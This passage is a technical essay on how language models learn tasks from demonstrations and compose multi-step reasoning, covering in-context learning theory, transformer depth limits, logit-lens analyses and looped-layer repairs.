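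| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra could therefore often handle four or five hops, although it still lost accuracy as the chain grew. It may have helped that the model is looped, meaning it runs the same layers more than once. The service reported no reasoning tokens in any trial. But one person wrote all the questions, and the model may have skipped steps. For instance, surnames vary little in length, so only a few elements are plausible answers.

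Another prompt was more like the few-shot tasks of 2020. It contained one coded message with its solution, and the models had to decode a second message without writing any steps. Both models failed all 20 attempts.

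## What demonstrations convey: recognizing a task or learning its steps

GPT-3's developers left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations in its prompt or recognizes one from its training. If demonstrations mostly help a model recognize a task it already knows, a new combination of steps may not match any task from its training, even when the model can do every step.

### The Bayesian account

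Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the recognition view into mathematics. They assume that a hidden "concept" lies behind each training document, such as the usual contents and order of a short biography. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. A few-shot prompt sets off the same inference, and the model continues with whatever concept the demonstrations seem to share. In symbols,

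p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The probability of an output is thus an average over all the concepts the model has learned, weighted by how likely each concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept). The prior, p(concept), is how likely the concept was before the model read the prompt.

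Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose a model can continue such sentences in two ways, with a nationality or an occupation, and that occupations were four times as common in training. Suppose also that each demonstration has a probability of 0.8 if the task is nationality and 0.1 if it is occupation. These numbers are invented to illustrate how demonstrations shift the weight the model gives each task.

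| Demonstrations read | Weight on nationality | Weight on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |

Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of nationality by eight, so after two, "Polish" is a far more likely continuation than "a physicist". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks toward zero. The proof holds even though a prompt of unrelated sentences looks unlike ordinary text. It requires that the model has learned the right concept and that the demonstrations distinguish it from the others.

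A new composite task may violate the second condition. Suppose the demonstrations pair each person with the capital of their country, so that Einstein goes with Berlin and Gandhi with New Delhi. If the model has no concept for this pairing, the concept's prior is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of evidence still gives zero. Further demonstrations only shift probability among the concepts the model has.

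Xie and colleagues tested this on small models that they trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose as they added demonstrations, up to 64, when the prompts came from the same five concepts, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new random concepts.

Those new concepts were random, though, not combinations of the old ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen tasks if it stored content and form separately and had learned general operations such as copying or reordering. A new combination could then have a nonzero prior, so the account predicts failure only if a model stores whole tasks rather than the operations within them.

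It is also unclear how literally to take the mathematics. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which models imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of functions absent from their training. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes contrary evidence that language models violate a consistency condition any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter.

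### Random labels

The best-known evidence that demonstrations help models recognize a task came from giving models wrong answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A typical prompt had 16 demonstrations, such as movie reviews marked positive or negative. The researchers replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the possible answers.

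When the demonstrations paired inputs with random labels, accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations. Evidently they had not identified the task from how inputs matched labels.

Other changes reduced accuracy more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Removing either the labels or the inputs left the models about as accurate as they were with no demonstrations, or worse. So the demonstrations mainly conveyed what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

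Classification is a favorable case for this result because the model chooses from a short list of labels, and a label such as "positive" is already meaningful. Joining letters or adding numbers offers no such list, and Min and colleagues didn't test tasks in which the model has to write an open answer. Labels also sometimes mattered. On one set of financial news, random labels lowered the score of the open model GPT-J by nearly 14 points.

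### Tasks that models had to learn

Later experiments changed the labels so that a model couldn't follow them just by recognizing the task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped every label in the demonstrations, so that good reviews were labeled negative and bad ones positive. They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the flip would keep its accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would score close to zero.

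When the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Since each question had two possible answers, the model followed the flipped labels on the other 77.5% of questions. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The demonstrations disrupted how these models normally used the labels but did not get them to follow the flipped ones.

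GPT-3 did better when it did not have to override the labels' usual meanings. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) removed all instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, reassigned for each prompt. With 16 demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 matched its accuracy with ordinary labels, while smaller models gained little from extra demonstrations. With random labels, accuracy was roughly the same at every model size and for every number of demonstrations. Pan and colleagues conclude that recognizing a task and learning one are separate abilities, and that learning one requires a large model.

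The number task used by Pan and colleagues is a small composite in which step f judges the review and step g turns the judgment into a 0 or a 1. GPT-3 learned this combination from demonstrations that showed only the final answers, but it already knew how to do f, and g was only a table with a few entries. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such learning could be an advanced form of task recognition.

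A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Such a task is unlikely to have appeared in its training, but according to the post, a model could have learned the general operation of shuffling labels.

There is even evidence of learning with longer combinations. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, generated puzzles by combining operations such as reversing, shifting, swapping and repeating symbols. The prompts showed only inputs and outputs.

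| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69% |
| PaLM | 74% |
| text-davinci-003 | 75% |
| text-davinci-003, with symbols replaced by random tokens | 58% |

These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that a new combination of steps matches nothing the model has learned. They average over easy and hard puzzles, so they don't show how accuracy fell as puzzles required more operations. On a much harder set of grid puzzles, text-davinci-002 solved only 64 of 800. But GPT-3-era models could often infer a composed rule when the prompt contained all the material and each symbol was its own token.

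### Why answers leave the steps open

Even a perfect learner may be unable to recover a procedure from its answers. Mirchandani and colleagues illustrate their puzzles with a rule that turns three numbers into two. These pairs follow the same rule:

```text
2 7 4, 7 2
6 1 9, 1 6
8 3 5,
```

Mirchandani and colleagues describe the rule as swapping the first two numbers and removing the third, so the next output is "3 8". At least two other procedures fit the examples just as well.

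| Procedure | Output for 8 3 5 | Output for 8 3 5 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two, remove the third | 3 8 | 3 8 1 |
| Reverse the list, remove the first | 3 8 | 5 3 8 |
| Keep only the first two and swap them | 3 8 | 3 8 |

The three procedures give the same answer on every list of three numbers, so a thousand more demonstrations of that length would not distinguish them. Their answers differ on a list of four. This is a problem for length generalization in particular, because a model can follow a procedure that is right on every input like those in the prompt and wrong on all longer ones. Writing the intermediate list into one demonstration would remove most of the doubt about which procedure is intended.

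Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, calculated how much intermediate results can help. Let H be the set of possible single steps and T the number of steps in the task. There are then |H|ᵀ possible procedures. To get the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner that sees only answers needs at most about

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

demonstrations. If the demonstrations include every intermediate result, the learner can identify each step separately, and

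(ln|H| + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀

are enough. Here ε₀ is a fraction of inputs, and any two different steps must disagree on more than that fraction. The number of steps now enters only through its logarithm. The table applies the formulas to a set of 100 possible steps, with δ at 5% and both ε and ε₀ at 10%.

| Steps in the task | Answers only | With intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 | 83 |
| 5 | 260 | 92 |
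| 10 | 490 | 99 |

These guarantees apply to an ideal learner with no prior information about which steps are likely. A language model has strong priors, so it can sometimes succeed from two or three demonstrations. The direction of the result therefore matters more than the counts.

Ambiguity also can't explain all the errors in the GPT-3 experiments. If a model had picked a different procedure that fit the demonstrations, its wrong answers would follow that procedure. When code-davinci-002 failed to join last letters after seeing answer-only demonstrations, it wrote a single letter or repeated an input word. No sensible procedure that turns "think, machine" into "ke" would produce those answers.

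### Showing the parts as well as the whole

Liu and colleagues tried to improve 12 open models' performance on nine composite tasks by adding demonstrations of the separate steps, but this usually made the models worse.

A symbol marked each operation, so a model had to learn from the prompt what the symbol meant. In one task, an asterisk before two words meant replacing them with their opposites, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order.

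| Demonstration | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap only | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

The model then had to answer a new question with both symbols, such as "* Rich Humble #", where the correct output is "Proud Poor". Prompts contained 2 to 30 demonstrations of each simple task and up to 10 of the composite task, in random order.

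Adding demonstrations of the composite task raised accuracy, but adding demonstrations of the simple tasks lowered it for most of the models. Llama-13B lost 7.5 points on average as the number of demonstrations per simple task rose from 2 to 30.

In many of the wrong answers, the models carried out only one of the two operations. As the researchers added demonstrations of opposites, the models more often gave just the opposites in their original order, and fewer answers were correct. The models seem to have matched the question to one of the tasks in the prompt, favoring tasks that appeared more often.

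To find out what the models were matching, Liu and colleagues altered the composite demonstrations in two ways. In one version, they kept the asterisk and the hash sign but replaced the words and the operation with an unrelated task, putting words into capitals. Adding simple demonstrations still changed the models' accuracy. In the other version, they kept the words but replaced the symbols with brackets in both the composite demonstrations and the question. Adding simple demonstrations then had almost no effect. So the models matched questions to demonstrations mainly by their symbols. They treated a question with an asterisk as similar to other inputs with an asterisk, whether or not it also had a hash sign.

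The researchers also studied attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier text, in Mistral-7B, another open model. They recorded its output in three of the middle layers for 100 simple and 100 composite questions. The outputs for the two groups were as similar to each other as the outputs within each group. On a different composite task, which the model did well, the two groups' outputs were clearly distinct. This is consistent with the model failing to recognize that the questions were composite, but comparing two tasks can't show that the similarity caused the errors.

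Written steps did not reliably fix the problem. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its intermediate result. It should then have only swapped the two words, but it wrote "Respect Grow", which also replaces each word with its opposite.

Labeling the position of every step did help. Liu and colleagues rewrote the simple demonstrations as composite ones, with question marks in place of the missing step. An example of opposites became "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", and an example of swapping had its question marks at step 1. The table gives accuracy over the nine tasks, with 30 demonstrations of each simple task and two of the composite.

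| Model | Answers only | Chain of thought | Labeled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-65B | 63.4% | 64.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% |

Labeled steps gave the best score for 10 of the 12 models. The labels indicated where in the procedure each skill belonged, which an ordinary mixture of demonstrations leaves unclear. Decomposed prompting, which did very well on picking the k-th letter of a word, avoids this ambiguity by keeping the demonstrations of each step in a separate prompt.

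### New algorithms for GPT-4 and Gemini

Stronger models also failed to learn unfamiliar procedures from demonstrations. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) invented tasks that combine simple operations in ways unlikely to appear in any model's training data. One task uses strings such as "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql".

1. Start at the first word, "ab", and write down its right-hand neighbor, "xy".
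2. Find the word that begins with the last two letters of the current word. Here that is "ab4fq". Write down its neighbor, "wv7ql".
3. Repeat until no word matches. Nothing begins with "fq", so the answer is "xy wv7ql".

The real inputs had dozens of words, and the researchers added false trails by making the neighbors match one another too. Given eight input-output pairs, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro solved none of the problems. Neither thirty-two pairs nor a plain-English description of the procedure helped. The score stayed at 0% even when the demonstrations spelled out every match. GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code.

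The prompt contained the full procedure, so a failure to recognize a new task doesn't explain this result. GPT-4 was also poor at the individual steps. Even with the false trails removed, at most 41% of the steps in its written answers were correct. The answers in the printed demonstrations run from 11 to 16 words, and a model with 90% of steps correct would still get a 12-word answer entirely right only 28% of the time.

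A second task asks for the chain of matched words in reverse, with a calculated number beside each. GPT-4 scored 6% on it with bare input-output pairs and 42% with detailed worked solutions. Thomm and colleagues point out that a model given worked solutions is following a procedure someone else designed, rather than working out how to combine the steps itself.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, gives clearer evidence of a recognition problem. It could not infer the neighbor task from examples alone, but it reached 70% with a description of the procedure and a chain of thought, so it could do most of what the task required once the task was described.

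### Steps without demonstrations

A model can produce the steps of a task without learning them from demonstrations. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, the 2022 paper by Kojima and colleagues, gave no demonstrations and put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. Text-davinci-002 then wrote out its reasoning and, after a second prompt, gave its final answer.

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith |
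|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 17.7% |
| Eight answer-only demonstrations | 33.8% |
| No demonstrations, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| Eight chain-of-thought demonstrations | 91.7% |

The added sentence contains nothing about arithmetic, so the model must already have known how to solve most of these two-operation problems. Eight demonstrations with correct answers drew out much less of that knowledge. They may even have hindered the model, because demonstrations convey a format, and in an answer-only prompt the answer immediately follows the question.

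Written demonstrations still added 13 points, some of which may come from their style. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on school math problems, using chains of thought from other tasks, such as judging sentences about sports, as demonstrations. The models copied the layout and wording of those chains but still did arithmetic. Their accuracy was significantly higher than with "Let's think step by step" and in some cases close to what they achieved with real math demonstrations.

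But the content of the steps still matters. Yang and colleagues also corrupted the demonstrations, either by changing the final answers or by swapping operations in the reasoning, such as plus for minus. This did little damage with four or five demonstrations, but with 40, accuracy on the math problems fell by about half. On the coin-flip puzzle, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to systematically reverse its answers. Experiments with only a few wrong demonstrations, which had suggested that correctness hardly matters, therefore understated how much a model can learn from them.

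### Demonstrations for models trained to reason

Many models from 2025 and 2026 write long chains of thought without being asked, so they no longer need demonstrations to show them that they should write out their steps. There is little evidence on whether demonstrations still help, and most of it comes from experiments designed to study other questions.

Demonstrations can reduce accuracy when the question is already clear. Qwen3.6-27B judged palindromes less accurately with one or four demonstrations than with none, even when it wrote out its reasoning. Palindromes are familiar, so a single example adds little except something to imitate.

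Demonstrated steps matter more when the task is new. Thomm and colleagues found that o1-preview was more accurate when given hand-written solutions than when asked to find its own steps. Two of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Demonstrations with labeled steps raised the smaller model's score from 58.2% to 75.1% and the larger's from 71.3% to 88.7%. Ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations raised the smaller model's score by only 2.5 points, so after this training it still had difficulty matching each skill to its place.

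Demonstrations can also convey a style of reasoning. Yang and colleagues used long chains of thought from three reasoning models as demonstrations for ordinary models.

| Model and task | Short demonstrations | Long demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, last letters of four words | 41.7% | 76.0–88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 26.8% | 34.5–46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 77.0% | 62.0–82.5% |

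The ranges cover the three sources. In the last row, the longest chains caused the drop in performance, which suggests that a small model can make mistakes when it imitates reasoning longer than it can carry out correctly.

### Where the explanation applies

Failure to recognize the task is most plausible as the bottleneck when the demonstrations are the only statement of the task, as they were in the prompts that paired word lists with joined letters and in the tests that asked newer models to infer a chain of facts from bare pairs. Adding a sentence of instruction is a simple check. If accuracy jumps, as it did for o1-preview, the model already had the skills but had not worked out the task from the demonstrations.

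The wording of a word problem or a multi-hop question already specifies what to find, so demonstrations aren't needed to show that "the capital of Hamlet's country" calls for a country and then its capital. A model that answers "Denmark" has found the right chain of steps but stopped before the last one. Text-davinci-002's jump in accuracy on MultiArith is further evidence that the model could already interpret the problems it was getting wrong.

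Failures on the SCAN benchmark are hard to explain by missing steps alone. Even with written steps for every kind of command in its prompt, code-davinci-002 failed most of the test. It solved nearly all of it when least-to-most prompting broke the commands into shorter ones, because the model then had less to work out between one written result and the next.

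## Unwritten steps: what a model can compute before it answers

GPT-3 has 96 layers and runs each of them once per token, whether the answer takes one step or ten. If the prompt calls for an immediate answer, every step leading to the answer's first token has to fit into those layers. A model could therefore identify the task and store every fact it needs, yet run out of layers before it finishes. Computer scientists have proved several versions of this limit, but none of the proofs covers two-step questions for a model as deep as GPT-3. Studies of what happens inside the layers come closer to explaining why models fail on such questions.

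### One pass, in one direction

GPT-3 is a transformer, like nearly all language models of its time. Each position can use information from earlier positions, but only what the layers below have already produced. If layer 40 computes that Hamlet's country is Denmark, only layers 41 to 96 can use that result in the same pass.

The number of layers limits how many dependent operations a model can perform in sequence. A longer prompt doesn't raise that limit, although it gives the model more positions to process in parallel.

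### What a single layer cannot do

The simplest limit applies to a single transformer layer. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered prompts that contain two lists of n facts each, followed by a question. The first list names people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), the second gives professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and the question asks for the profession of John's mother.

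The attention in a layer consists of H separate heads. Each head collects d numbers for every position, with p bits per number. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The left side is the amount of information about professions that can reach the question. The right side is the number of bits needed to write down a list of n entries, each with n possible values.

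The proof models the layer as a game with three players. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to tell him "Helen". Faye doesn't know that he will need Helen's entry, so her message has to cover the whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, so she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't reliably answer a question about an entry where they differ.

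An attention head has the same problem. At the word "John" in the question, it computes a weighted average of vectors from the text, but it sets the weights before the layer has identified John's mother. The professions contribute a weighted sum of d numbers, plus one number for their total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits.

The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for random lists. If the layer falls short by R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p bits, it gets at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of the questions wrong. The table applies this bound to a layer that can carry 8,320 bits, with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number.

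| Entries per list | Bits needed | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,483 | None |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 21,932 | 20.7% |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 31.2% |

The guaranteed error rate never exceeds one third, however long the lists become.

GPT-3's layers are much wider, with 96 heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one layer can carry 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies only when each list has more than about 14,350 entries. Such a prompt would contain some 28,700 sentences, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out composition even in a single layer of GPT-3 for any prompt that fits. Real attention may still fail on much shorter prompts, because the proof lets the players encode their messages in any way, while a head can only output a weighted sum.

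The difficulty in the proof also comes from having to search a list before knowing which entry matters, and has little to do with having two hops. The step from Grace to Helen adds no difficulty. Peng and colleagues point out that the argument also works for a one-hop prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends by asking where Einstein was born, if the answer has to appear at the last token. Additional layers remove this obstacle, because a later layer can set its attention weights after an earlier one has retrieved "Helen".

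### Longer chains in deeper models

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a similar limit for models with any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups, in which each lookup uses the previous result and most also use an item from the question. For a prompt of N tokens, they showed that a model with L layers fails if

Hdp ≤ N^(1/16ᴸ).

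With one more layer, L + 1 in total, a model can solve the task even if its size grows only as a power of log N.

The task is hard because the prompt puts the list for the last lookup first and the question at the end. The model processes each token using only that token and the text before it, so what it computes from the lists can't depend on the question. It can start the lookups only when it reaches the question, and it has to do them one after another.

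For real models, the formula describes how difficulty grows but doesn't give a usable limit. It would apply to a two-layer model as wide as GPT-3 only if the prompt had about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens.

Chains that don't depend on a late question can take far fewer layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a task in which a model starts at one symbol, finds the last earlier place where that symbol occurred, moves to the symbol right after it, and repeats this k times. The task seems to need k steps in sequence, but a transformer can do it in

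⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops take 5 layers, and 1,000 hops take 11.

A model can follow a chain of hops in fewer layers than hops by doubling the distance covered at each step. It first computes, for every position in the text, where one hop leads. It then looks up the result stored at that destination, which gives the place two hops away. Repeating the lookup gives four hops, then eight. Most of these results are irrelevant to the final answer, but computing them requires no extra layers because the model processes all positions at once.

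By this formula, 96 layers would be enough for more hops than any text could contain. The number of layers a question needs therefore depends less on how many hops it has than on whether the model can work on several parts of the chain at once.

### Limits that rest on conjectures

Peng and colleagues also give an argument that covers chains of any length and models with any fixed number of layers, but it depends on an unproved conjecture. They first show that an ordinary computer can reproduce a transformer's forward pass with very little memory. The computer keeps a few counters to mark its place in the text, and it recalculates each layer's output whenever a later layer needs it instead of storing it. This is slow, but the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a prompt of a million tokens, a counter takes 20 bits.

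Complexity theorists use L for the class of problems that a computer can solve with this little memory. A second class, NL, also lets the computer guess, and counts a problem as solved if some series of guesses would succeed. Most theorists believe that guessing helps (L ≠ NL), but nobody has proved it.

Deciding whether any chain of steps from a permitted list connects a starting point to a goal is one of the hardest problems in NL, and it closely resembles multi-step reasoning. If L ≠ NL, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for prompts of every length. Evaluating a large arithmetic or logical formula whose parts feed into one another is at least as hard.

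| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| One layer can't combine two sufficiently long lists (Peng and colleagues) | Proved outright |
| L layers can't do L lookups that depend on a late question, if the prompt is long enough (Chen and colleagues) | Proved outright |
| About log₂ k layers are enough for k hops through a text | Proved outright |
| Substantially fewer layers are not enough for those k hops | A conjecture about parallel computing |
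| No fixed number of layers is enough for chains of every length (Peng and colleagues) | L ≠ NL |

Several results in 2026 came close to settling the last conjecture. OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL, which means that random coin flips add nothing to what a computer can do with logarithmic memory. In October, Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released a proof of this in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The conjecture remains open because coin flips are weaker than the guesses allowed in NL.

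As of November 2026, no one had proved whether L equals NL. *NL = UL* (Hoza, 2026), dated November 20, showed that guessing is just as powerful when at most one series of guesses can succeed. UL lies between L and NL, so this result would have been trivial if L = NL had already been proved. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026), dated November 10, described it as unknown whether two other classes differ, one much smaller than L and NL and one much larger. A proof that L ≠ NL would have shown that they do.

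Even if the conjecture is true, it has little bearing on short chains. Peng and colleagues note that the limit applies only when the task's depth exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is 11 for GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. They call their results warnings because the proofs don't establish the length at which a model must start to fail.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought gets around these limits by sending results back to the first layer. Once a model has written "Hamlet's country is Denmark", "Denmark" becomes ordinary input to the next pass, and the model can use all 96 layers to find the capital. If the model writes ten tokens before its answer, the longest chain of dependent operations can run through the layers eleven times, or 1,056 layers.

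A token from GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys only about 16 bits, while the model's internal state at that position is a list of 12,288 numbers in each layer. Later positions can read these lists through attention, but only in layers above the ones that produced them, and only the written token is fed back into the first layer.

Chen and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that writing intermediate steps makes a difference. The chain of L lookups that a model with L layers fails to complete is easy for a one-layer model that can write L intermediate results. Earlier work that they summarize showed that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it can write enough steps. The number of operations in such an algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

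The model has to write enough steps, though. Peng and colleagues considered long chains in which a model applies the same function again and again. They proved that a single layer needs a number of written tokens that grows at least in proportion to

√(n / Hdp),

where n is the number of entries in the function's list. Quadrupling the length of the list doubles this minimum. A brief remark before the answer therefore can't replace the work for long enough chains.

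LaMDA 137B failed to join the last letters of words when the demonstrations put the reasoning after the answer. That failure fits this account, because the model can't use steps it writes after an answer to compute that answer.

But these proofs concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights. They don't show that training on ordinary text would find such weights, or that a model would write useful steps.

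### Why the proofs don't explain two failed hops

These limits cannot explain why a model with dozens of layers fails to combine two facts. The doubling construction uses three layers to follow two hops through a text, and GPT-3 had 96. The proofs also concern facts listed in the prompt, while most two-hop questions put to GPT-3 relied on facts stored in its weights. The one-layer theorem does not restrict what a layer does after attention, so a layer with both lists built into its weights could answer every question about them.

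In the SOCRATES tests, the best models did far better on two-hop questions when the middle answer was a country than when it was a year. The number of layers can't explain this difference by itself, because a limit on depth would affect questions with the same number of hops equally.

Depth may still matter in practice, because a trained model doesn't use all its layers to combine facts. It may use many of them just to find the first one. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, the letters of a word didn't become easy to detect until just under halfway through the layers. Any step that uses those letters must happen in the remaining layers.

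### Following a question through the layers

Researchers can look for the middle answer before a model produces its final one. A common method, the logit lens, converts the vector at a token position in a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. If a model is asked for the capital of Hamlet's country and "Denmark" becomes likely at layer 40, the model has probably found the bridge entity by then.

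A model can find the bridge entity and still answer incorrectly. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues proposed that the second lookup may start too late. Suppose a model normally finds the capital of Denmark in its lower layers, when it reads the word "Denmark". The two-hop question doesn't contain that word, and the model works out "Denmark" only after those layers have finished. The higher layers then have to find the capital, and they may not contain that fact in a usable form. A model in this situation would often answer with the bridge entity, as Qwen3-1.7B typically did when it failed such questions.

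Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in August 2026 on a model small enough to examine in detail. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, they invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation, as "capital" links Denmark to Copenhagen. They then trained an 8-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and on 273,600 two-hop combinations.

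The two-hop examples combined only 95% of the facts. The model saw the remaining 2,000 facts only on their own, so the researchers could test four kinds of new combination.

| First fact used in training combinations? | Second fact used in training combinations? | Result for new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Stayed near chance |
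| No | No | Stayed near chance |

The model had learned all the single facts almost perfectly, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. It could combine two facts even if it had never seen the first one in a combination, but it failed if it had never seen the second one in a combination.

The logit lens showed why the position of the fact might matter. By layer 5, the bridge entity was highly probable at the position of the first relation. The probability of the final answer then began to rise at the position of the second relation. The first hop took up more than half of the model's eight layers, so the second had to happen in the upper layers.

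To check that the model used this middle result, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 numbers in the two-hop question with those from a different single fact that led to the same bridge entity. If two facts both lead to Denmark, for example, the numbers from one should work in place of those from the other. Early in training, the replacement usually spoiled the answer. As training continued, it worked more often, and accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time. Inserting random noise made the answers worse, which confirmed that the model depended on the numbers at that position.

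For single facts, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the model's final output almost perfectly from its state at layer 5. The lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only converted it into a form the model could output. For two-hop questions, the same kind of formula was much less accurate, because the upper layers still had to use the bridge entity to look up the answer.

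A fact that the model had seen only on its own was therefore available in the lower layers but not in the upper layers, where the second hop takes place. Training on combinations had taught the upper layers to look up the facts in those combinations, but this didn't carry over to other facts.

### Repairing the model by reusing its layers

Zhang and colleagues repaired the model in two ways, and both support this account. First, they gave the upper layers extra training on the 2,000 neglected facts. They supplied each fact as a pair of internal representations, in the form a bridge entity and a relation would have partway through a two-hop question. This training contained no two-hop examples, yet accuracy on the failing combinations improved substantially.

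In the second repair, the researchers made the model's top four layers share the weights of the bottom four, so it ran the same four layers twice. Any fact the layers could look up on the first run was also available on the second, including facts that had never appeared in a combination.

The last three columns of the table show accuracy on combinations that used at least one fact the model had seen only on its own. The researchers also repeated the test with a more modern design based on Llama, and with real facts from the public database Wikidata, written as sentences.

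| Looped model and data | Only the first fact new to combinations | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Running four layers twice gives the same depth as running eight different layers once, so the basic repair added no depth and reduced the number of separate layers. The original model had enough layers for two hops but had stored some of its knowledge in the wrong ones.

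Reusing weights is enough only if the layers can use their own output as input. A loop feeds the bridge entity back in as a list of numbers, which must resemble the list the entity would produce as an ordinary word. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They compared the list for the bridge entity at layer 5 with the list for the same entity at layer 1 when it appeared in the input. The similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

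A chain of thought solves the same problem more simply. Once a model has written "Denmark", the word becomes part of its input, so the lower layers receive it in the same form as in training. This may explain why written steps helped even on two-hop questions, where the model probably had enough layers.

GPT-3 was much larger than this model and learned from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-3 failed for the same reason. The result also depends on which facts had already appeared as second hops in training, which few researchers can check for a model trained on the web.

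### Answers with no visible middle step

Larger models don't always work through a question in this way. Khandelwal and Pavlick, who measured the compositionality gap in newer models, also applied the logit lens to tasks of the form g(f(x)). In some cases, they detected the middle result f(x) before the answer, but in others the models answered correctly without any detectable sign of it.

The second pattern was more common when a linear formula could convert the model's representation of x directly into its representation of g(f(x)). In those cases, the model may have learned the two-step relation as a single step. Similarly, someone who has often read that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can name the capital of the tower's country without thinking of France.

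The "too late" explanation can't account for these direct answers if the model never produces a bridge entity. However, the logit lens finds an intermediate result only if the model represents it in roughly the same form as an output. It would miss a result stored in some other form, so the absence of a signal is weaker evidence than its presence.

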